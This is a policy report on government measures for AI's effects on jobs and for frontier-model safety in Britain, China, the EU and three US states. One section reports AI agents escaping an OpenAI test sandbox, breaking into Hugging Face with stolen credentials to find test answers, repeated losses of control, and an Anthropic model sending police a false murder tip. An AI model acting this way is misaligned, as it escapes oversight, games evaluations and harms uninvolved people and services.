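On 24 November 2026 the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked the Department for Work and Pensions how it was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. The minister Andrew Western replied on 30 November that the Chancellor had announced an additional £23 million for AIEI at the Budget, according to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026). He cited no findings from the institute, which had launched nearly six months earlier. The documents it published in June set out plans and partnerships but contain no results of their own, so there may have been little for him to cite on entry-level jobs.

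Western also pointed to the AI Taskforce, which ministers launched in July 2026 and the Minister for AI leads. It has no connection with the American task force and does not test models. Unlike AIEI, it sets the government's overall strategy on AI, and it is meant to "unlock the opportunities AI presents for growth". A warning from AIEI about job losses would therefore reach ministers who have also promised to speed up adoption. That may be useful, because they could change the terms on which they encourage adoption, but they would also have a reason to play the warning down.

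The response Western described consists almost entirely of training and work placements. Any adult in Britain can take free AI courses, and the government wants 10 million workers to have AI skills by 2030. Schemes such as TechFirst and new AI placements under the Jobs Guarantee are meant to help more than 400,000 young people, including graduates looking for a first job.

These measures suit a gradual change in which employers still want people but expect different skills. They would help much less if AI removed many jobs at once, because newly trained people would compete for fewer vacancies. The government would then have to decide how long to support people without work, how much to pay them and whether to slow the layoffs. Western's answer did not address that case. AIEI's scenarios are meant to include AI's effects on employment and the public finances, so ministers could use them to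 estimate how many people a support plan would have to cover and what it would cost.

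## How does China assess the employment risks of AI?

Chinese officials must assess the employment risk of certain AI projects before approving them, in sectors that companies need permission to enter. This requirement comes from guidelines that the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, made public on 23 October 2026. The American hub and Britain's AIEI study effects on employment but have no role in approvals. The Chinese guidelines bind officials but only encourage companies, and nobody has yet defined how large an effect must be to require an assessment. Workers who have already lost their jobs to AI get firmer protection from existing labour law, as arbitrators and courts in three cities have interpreted it.

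### What State Council guidelines are

China calls this kind of document "opinions". It ranks below the legislature's laws, the State Council's regulations, and the rules of ministries and provincial governments. Those three can put duties on companies and, within limits, penalise them, but opinions cannot. China's statutes on penalties and licensing do not let officials use opinions to create fines or permit requirements.

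The State Council (2025) addressed its opinions on "AI Plus", the national drive to spread AI, to every provincial government and every ministry and commission. These bodies answer to the State Council, so they are expected to follow the opinions, and they normally respond with plans of their own. Companies have no legal duty to follow them. Chinese opinions reach cities and counties through the chain of command, whereas American executive orders do not apply to state governments.

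### From AI Plus to the October guidelines

The AI Plus opinions of August 2025 called for stronger assessment of employment risks (Geopolitechs, *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*). In January 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security said it was drafting a document on AI and jobs (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*).

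In June the State Council issued its employment plan for 2026 to 2030. According to Caixin Global (2026), the plan identifies a mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs as the main problem in the job market. Its "bottom line" is avoiding large-scale unemployment. It also directs the state to start tracking how AI creates and destroys jobs (The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority*) and to build a mechanism for assessing how major policies and projects affect employment, whether or not they involve AI. In July the ministry and three other government bodies called for faster work on an assessment system specifically for AI (ET Net, 2026).

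On 10 October a vice minister, Li Zhong, announced an initiative to promote employment in response to AI, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). The General Office issued the guidelines on 16 October and published them on 23 October. By then, officials had been promising for fourteen months to assess AI's employment risks but had not published a method for doing so.

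### The 18 tasks

Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news service, listed all 18 tasks. The General Office grouped them into six areas.

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Creating jobs with AI | Open up work in emerging fields; help small firms keep and add staff; support new kinds of AI start-up; define new AI occupations |
| Making adoption friendlier to employment | Find AI-related jobs in traditional industries; reduce displacement; set up employment-risk assessment |
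| Skills | Train AI specialists; run AI training programmes for other workers |
| Employment services | Use AI to deliver employment policy; improve job services; support people who change jobs |
| Rights and social security | Adapt labour protections to work alongside AI; cover flexible workers; adjust how income is shared |
| Monitoring and response | Strengthen monitoring and early warning; research the effects on jobs; prepare a response to the risks |

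Most of the list is about creating jobs, training people and helping them find work. The evaluation is in the second and last areas.

### Assessing a project before approval

China keeps a national list of business activities that are closed to investors or open only with official permission. If an AI project is subject to these market-access rules and could have a "relatively large" impact on employment, reviewers are to assess that risk as part of the market-access review. Zhang Ying (2026), in *人工智能就业风险审查*, a legal analysis of the guidelines, regards this requirement as the part with the most institutional weight. It adds employment risk to a procedure that can already stop a project, without creating a separate permit.

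The limit to these sectors probably excludes much of the office work that researchers consider most exposed to AI, because companies can automate it without applying for new permission. Running taxis requires a licence, so a company that wanted to replace drivers with self-driving cars across a large city would be an obvious candidate for assessment. An online shop that switches its customer service to a chatbot already has permission to trade and applies for nothing new, so officials would probably never assess the change.

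Zhang Ying points out that the General Office did not define what counts as a large impact, prescribe a method or set a penalty. Five hundred lost jobs would have little effect on Shanghai but could seriously harm a small county town, so a single national threshold would suit neither. Officials also have to decide whether to subtract the jobs a project creates from those it eliminates, since the new jobs may go to different people in a different province.

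It is also unclear who would assess the effects on jobs. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, writes that companies are asked to do this themselves, while Zhang Ying places the assessment inside the official review. If the applicant writes it, reviewers will rely on a forecast from the party seeking approval.

Some local governments are working on the broader assessment in the June plan. A draft from Beijing's Huairou district would have officials estimate job creation and unemployment risk whenever they make a major policy, select a major project or decide where to locate industry. The draft is broader than the October guidelines because it applies whether or not a project needs market-access approval, but it covers only what the government counts as major.

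### Monitoring, surveys and research

Officials will have to rely on monitoring for anything reviewers don't see. Government departments are to share industry and employment data and build systems to track jobs created, jobs lost and changes in the skills employers want. The General Office also ordered a special survey of how far AI has spread and how it has affected employment, according to the Chinese passages that ITHome (2026) reproduced.

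Universities and research institutes will host new centres on AI and employment, using resources they already have. The state's social science fund will pay for research on how AI may affect jobs and the distribution of income.

A special survey is needed because the existing unemployment figures don't separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy. In September, the unemployment rate in China's cities was 18% among non-students aged 16 to 24, against 5.2% for the urban workforce as a whole, according to 世界新聞網's *因應AI搶飯碗 中國開發相關新職缺管控失業*. The youth rate was 0.3 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

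Figures on AI adoption are also unclear. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported on 12 October that adoption "across key industries" had passed 80%. Eleven days later, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reported that just over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Both figures could be right if they count different things, but an early-warning system would need a single definition of adoption.

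If the monitoring finds problems, officials will handle them through their existing system for preventing mass unemployment. The General Office added AI to the risks this system covers and asked for contingency plans. It also told departments to deal jointly with risks to labour relations, which probably means disputes and protests over dismissals. A Renmin University professor argued in China Education Daily (2026) that warnings about jobs held by many people matter for social stability.

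### What officials and companies should do about the risk

The best-known proposal is the "unemployment buffer period". A company that introduces AI on a large scale would tell the affected workers in advance and help them retrain or move to other posts. The Chinese text only encourages companies to "explore" this, though some news reports described it as a requirement. The General Office set no length for the period and did not say whether workers would stay on full pay.

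China's Labour Contract Law already requires an employer that wants to lay off 20 or more people, or at least a tenth of its staff, to explain the plan to the union or the whole workforce 30 days ahead and report it to the labour authorities. The law lists major technological innovation among the permitted reasons for such layoffs. A buffer period would therefore add something only if it began earlier or came with real help in finding another job.

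Even a rich company may find it hard to provide that help. JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, plans to train 700,000 blue-collar workers for new roles, but Zhang Ying notes that robot maintenance will probably employ only about 10,000 of them. The rest would need other work. Most employers have much less money than JD.com, so Zhang Ying thinks the public will have to share the cost.

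The General Office also asked officials to manage the "scope, intensity and pace" of AI in labour-intensive industries, and to favour its use where workers are scarce or conditions are hazardous. Zhu Yanran (2026) reported for the business news service Yicai that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, named mining, work at height and disaster relief as priorities. These priorities make sense for jobs that nobody wants, since AI would displace no one, but they could hurt miners, whose dangerous jobs may be the best paid ones available locally.

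The table separates what the guidelines require from what they recommend.

| Measure | Who acts | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Employment-risk assessment | Officials reviewing projects in restricted sectors | Instruction to officials, without a threshold or method |
| Monitoring, data sharing and contingency plans | Government departments | Instruction to officials |
| Survey and research centres | Government departments, with universities and institutes | Instruction to officials |
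| Care over pace in labour-intensive industries | Government departments and local governments | Instruction to officials, without a measure of pace |
| Buffer period | Companies | Encouragement |
| Prompt payment of unemployment insurance | Social security offices | Existing right of workers who qualify |
| Wages, rest, leave and safety | Employers | Existing labour law |

Human resources departments and development and reform departments at every level of government coordinate the work, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). Zhang Ying expects supporting rules within one or two years that could make the assessment a routine compliance step, and advises companies to start recording now which jobs AI affects and what retraining they offered.

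### Dismissals blamed on AI

A worker in China who loses a job to AI can already challenge the dismissal, first before a labour arbitration commission and then in court. Employers have often relied on a clause in the Labour Contract Law that lets them end a contract when the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed so much that the contract can't be carried out, and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. An employer that uses the clause lawfully must give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, plus severance. A worker who is dismissed unlawfully can ask for the job back or receive twice the severance.

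According to Zhang Ying, adjudicators in Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing have held that bringing in AI is not such a change, because the company chose to do it. To dismiss the worker lawfully, the employer has to show that the post has gone for good, that it first tried retraining and transfer, and that it negotiated reasonably.

This protection is stronger than anything in the October guidelines because a worker can enforce it against a particular employer. But Chinese courts do not have to follow rulings from other cities, and employers can find ways around these rulings. A company that cites poor performance or a reorganisation, and never mentions AI, will mainly face questions about whether it followed the right procedure. Zhang Ying also gives the example of a team of ten whose work AI reduces to a job for three. The post still exists, so the other seven would struggle to show that the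 company acted unlawfully. The rulings also do not protect graduates whom companies never hired.

### The drive to spread AI

The State Council wants care over jobs, but it also wants AI used widely. Under AI Plus, it aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% penetration across society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*. The NDRC is responsible for both goals. At the press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng promised stronger early warning of job losses and also promised to deepen AI Plus with model projects, industry test centres and cheaper adoption.

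Officials and several Chinese academics see no contradiction between limiting job losses and developing AI. The Renmin professor argues that China can slow displacement without slowing AI, and that unmanaged job losses would create resistance to the technology. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, considers the guidelines an important shift because China used to let technology advance first and leave the labour market to adjust. She thinks the delay between AI becoming able to do something and firms using it for that gives policymakers time to prepare, according to El Balad's Arabic summary of a China Daily report.

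Economists outside the mainland were more worried about the delay between losing old jobs and gaining new ones. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore told 联合早报 (*中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*) that new technology often replaces workers quickly, while the industries that might employ them take time to appear. Since nobody can say what those industries will be, Chen would focus on slowing the replacement. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit said that each company saves money by cutting staff, but if all of them do it, their customers have less to spend and demand falls. Xu did not rule out future official guidance on layoffs.

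Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calls AI's effect on employment highly uncertain and wants institutions in place before the damage occurs. He would encourage services in which lower prices bring in many more customers, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* also argues for reforming social welfare and household registration, the system that ties many public benefits to a person's registered home. Without these reforms, migrant workers who lose a factory job in one province could find that much of their support is tied to another. Wei Qijia, a researcher at an NDRC institute, would go further than the guidelines and regulate job displacement that brings no benefit to society.

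Local officials have a target for how widely AI should spread by 2027 but no limit on how many jobs may be lost to it, so they will probably pay more attention to adoption than to job losses. Publishing a threshold for the risk assessment would be the simplest way to change that.

### Reviewing models before release

China's executive also requires companies to check AI models for safety before the public can use them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued interim measures on generative AI with six other bodies in July 2023. These are ministry-level rules, so they bind companies without a new statute. Before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops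 and uses only internally. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks and explains how to test for them. The developer puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, whereas CAISI and AISI concentrate on what a model could help an attacker do. Government offices have separate guidance, the CAC and NDRC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which does not specify how they should choose a model.

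## What do binding AI laws require that executive action does not?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that bind the companies developing the most capable AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, test it and fine a company that refuses. California, New York and Illinois have no such right to test, but they require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report the worst incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent audit every year. None of the four laws requires AI developers to report how their models affect employment, which governments still study through executive action.

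### The European Commission's power to test

The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold Biden used in 2023 and the American states use now. According to European Commission guidance, developers of these models have to notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025.

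The Commission's power to test models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Officials can first demand documents and information, as the European Commission's *Article 91* explains. If that information doesn't show whether a company is complying, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for these models, can test the model. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fine for refusing.

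Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it, at every level available to the company's own employees. The company must remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the test. Officials can also make it switch off any logging of their activity, which should stop it from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them.

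The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. The Accord requires no such check of their independence. But few organisations can test frontier models, and some of the best have probably worked for a developer recently.

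A company that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the evidence.

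If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and early evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings. The nearest American equivalent is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce gave Anthropic no details of its concern, whereas the Commission has to point to an apparent breach of the Act.

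The Commission does not have to test any particular model, and developers do not need its approval before a release. It has a right of access that Britain's AISI lacks, but it still has to show that it can use that right well. By early December it had held the testing power for only four months, while AISI has three years of experience.

The EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendments kept the testing power and widened the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or built into regulated products, to dates in 2027 and 2028. Two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. On the same day, the duty to mark AI-generated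 content began to apply to systems on the market before August.

### Three states with similar laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages from the same date. All three use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

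The states define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, but most apply only to "large" developers, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only a handful of models pass the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based. Developers can work out for themselves whether the state laws cover them, but they have to ask whether Executive Order 14409 does, because its threshold is classified.

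The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight.

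The framework must explain, among other things:

- how the company decides that a model has become dangerous enough to need safeguards
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models
- how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight

Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, as under the Accord, but California can fine it for not following them. A company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic had no such duty when it revised its safety policy in 2024.

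For each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The quarterly requirement applies even to models that a company never releases. Trump's June order does not cover those models because its reviews take place in the lead-up to a release.

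SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If one of them shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and report to directors every quarter.

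**New York's** act has no whistleblower section, but it gives officials a larger role. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts. They must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Unlike a licensing law, the act gives officials no power to refuse a company whose model is dangerous.

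DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, enforces these filing duties and can write further reporting rules. It made its first full-time appointment only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But the act doesn't require companies to give the centre models to evaluate.

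**Illinois** goes furthest on audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to register from 2027 and, from 2028, to publish frameworks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not tie payment to the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

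The Accord does not require any of this to be made public. But Illinois auditors, like the Accord's, will check whether a company followed its own plan, not whether the plan is good. The act also requires them to use "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

Other states considered audits and dropped them. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give a "nascent" auditing industry time to grow, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois kept its version despite strong lobbying from the technology industry, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. The Accord may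 make the Illinois deadline easier to meet. If the six companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026, as they promised, auditors will have a year of practice before the Illinois duty begins.

### The laws and the executive measures compared

The table covers the parts of each measure that deal with the most capable models. The Accord column includes the commitments its six signatories made in December 2026.

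| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June 2026 order | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers that volunteer a model above a classified hacking threshold | Six companies that signed |
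| Government access to the model | On demand, including weights | None | None | None | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None |
| Independent audit | None each year, but the Commission can appoint outside testers | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | None | Yes, with no common standard or completion date |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | None | None |
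| Publication | Summary of training data | Framework, and a report with each model | As in California | As in California, plus the redacted audit | None | Dated plan for technical controls |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York | None | None |

All three states shorten the reporting limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

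### Incidents that nobody has to report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour do not count.

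According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack, and had cut them off from the internet. The models broke out through an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in with stolen credentials.

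The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it. KQED says that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. A state lawyer might therefore argue that the agents' escape was reportable under the fourth part, but would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had risen materially. The other three parts require physical injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused neither.

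IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI later told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Few of those cases, if any, would meet the definition. The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would not meet it either, although the Trump administration's October demand for notification covers such incidents.

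### Workers

Laws on AI and work mostly regulate the software that employers use to choose and manage people. The EU classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit workers, allocate tasks, monitor performance or influence promotion and dismissal. Developers will have to control the risks of these systems, document how they work and allow for human oversight. Employers will have to tell workers before using them. The Digital Omnibus moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*.

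Illinois has proposed rules that would make employers post notices explaining how they use an AI tool and naming the product and its vendor. In June 2026 the state's Department of Human Rights postponed a public hearing on the rules and set no new date, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them checked for bias every year.

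These rules deal with whether software treats people fairly, not with how many people have work, so an employer could obey all of them and still replace a whole department with AI. The laws on frontier models don't cover job losses either. The American state laws count deaths, injuries and property damage as catastrophic harm, so a million lost jobs would not qualify.

Legislatures have gone further than presidents and ministers on dangerous models, but they have mostly left measuring job losses to executive bodies such as the Labor Department's planned hub and Britain's AIEI. California's new layoff notices are an exception, and New York's bill on yearly displacement estimates would be another.

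### The record so far

California's SB 53 is the only one of the state laws with a track record, which covers eleven months. Most of the largest developers had already published safety frameworks before it took effect, as the legislature acknowledged in the law's text, so the number of frameworks is a poor measure of what the law has achieved. The law added a penalty for developers that ignore their own frameworks.

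A possible test case came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in February that an AI watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog could not sue OpenAI, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

SB 53 also hasn't stopped companies from weakening their safety promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. The law allows this if the company publishes and justifies the change.

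Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If California's total is very low, the narrow definition of an incident will be as likely an explanation as good safety.

The most important enforcement so far uses older law. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which his office called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem "identified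 by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, but the money probably matters less than the injunction Bonta also seeks, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, so the general law may give the state more control over a developer than SB 53 does.

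New York has been preparing to enforce its act. It has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### Cost and uneven rules

Companies complain mainly that each new state law adds different requirements. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls parts of New York's act a "marked departure" from California's. A large developer will have to register in two states, renew one registration every year and the other every two years, pay both states' fees and meet two different deadlines for reporting the same incident.

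California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a company can write one set for both. Reporting every incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets California's 15-day limit. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has called the two laws a "unified benchmark", according to her office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

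New York's legislature amended the state's law partly to bring it closer to California's. When Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws could still diverge, because DIGIT can add its own reporting rules.

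The objection that the state laws cost too much is weaker, because the expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A better objection is that a large company might reasonably decide that the occasional fine costs less than compliance, since a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of these companies.

Critics have also objected to judging a model's danger by its size. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, arguing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, still bases its definitions on computing power and revenue, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update them.

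The states have also allowed for a federal standard. California can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the federal version is at least as strict. A company that chooses this route breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The White House task force is building an incident-reporting system that may be voluntary. If the task force produces a strict enough written standard, California could make it enforceable for any developer that opts in. In Illinois, a federal substitute must also require independent audits.

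## Does executive evaluation prepare the way for legislation or replace it?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to submit models for testing or report jobs lost to AI. Federal evaluation still depends on orders and agreements. President Trump has also tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws, but several voluntary practices have become state law, and House members are drafting a bill that would make some of them federal requirements. No American law yet gives the government a right to test a model before release.

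### The order against state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Republicans in Congress tried it first, by attaching a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

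A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Federal law overrides state law if Congress passes a statute that does so, or if an agency makes a rule within the powers Congress gave it. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts Trump's AI order with the statutes on airlines and car emissions, in which Congress chose to override state law. Trump had no such statute for AI. He told officials to sue states, attach conditions to federal money, use existing agency powers and ask Congress for a law.

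| Instruction | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General to form an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Formed on 9 January |
| Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Still stalled in June |
| Commerce Department to say which states lose some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Still not issued on 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft put out for comment on 1 July |
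| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still stalled in June |
| White House advisers to recommend legislation | No date | Published on 20 March |

In the spring, Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* (2026) found that most of the agencies had missed their deadlines, and Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* (2026) still described the main steps as stalled in June. The Commerce list matters most because the broadband penalty applies only to states on it and because the FCC's 90-day period begins when Commerce publishes it.

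The broadband threat involves a lot of money, with about $21 billion left in a $42.45 billion programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). But Commerce has not told any state how it may spend the share meant for things other than building networks, such as training and telehealth. States with no AI laws have so far waited as long as California. Senators from both parties complained about the delay in September (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

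### Lawsuits and a letter

The first court case concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or health care, to take reasonable care against discrimination. Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law would force it to change what its chatbot says, violating its right to free speech, and that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case with a different argument, that the law authorised discrimination by exempting the use of AI to increase diversity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle as diversity fight heats* reported that a department official called the intervention the department's first constitutional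 challenge in an AI case.

No judge ruled on these arguments. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. The lawsuit probably sped up the change, but Polis had expressed reservations about the law when he signed it in 2024. On 1 July the FTC published its draft statement, which used the Colorado law as its example of a state law that federal law overrides. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law.

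The discrimination claim would not help the government against the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which deal with safety plans and incident reports. The government is more likely to challenge those laws on free speech grounds. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and xAI had made a similar complaint about Colorado's disclosure rules. If a court accepted that argument against a frontier law, the ruling would threaten the mandatory publication of safety plans, which is the main thing those laws add to what companies already do voluntarily.

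In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In November it formed another AI group, which coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. That group is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

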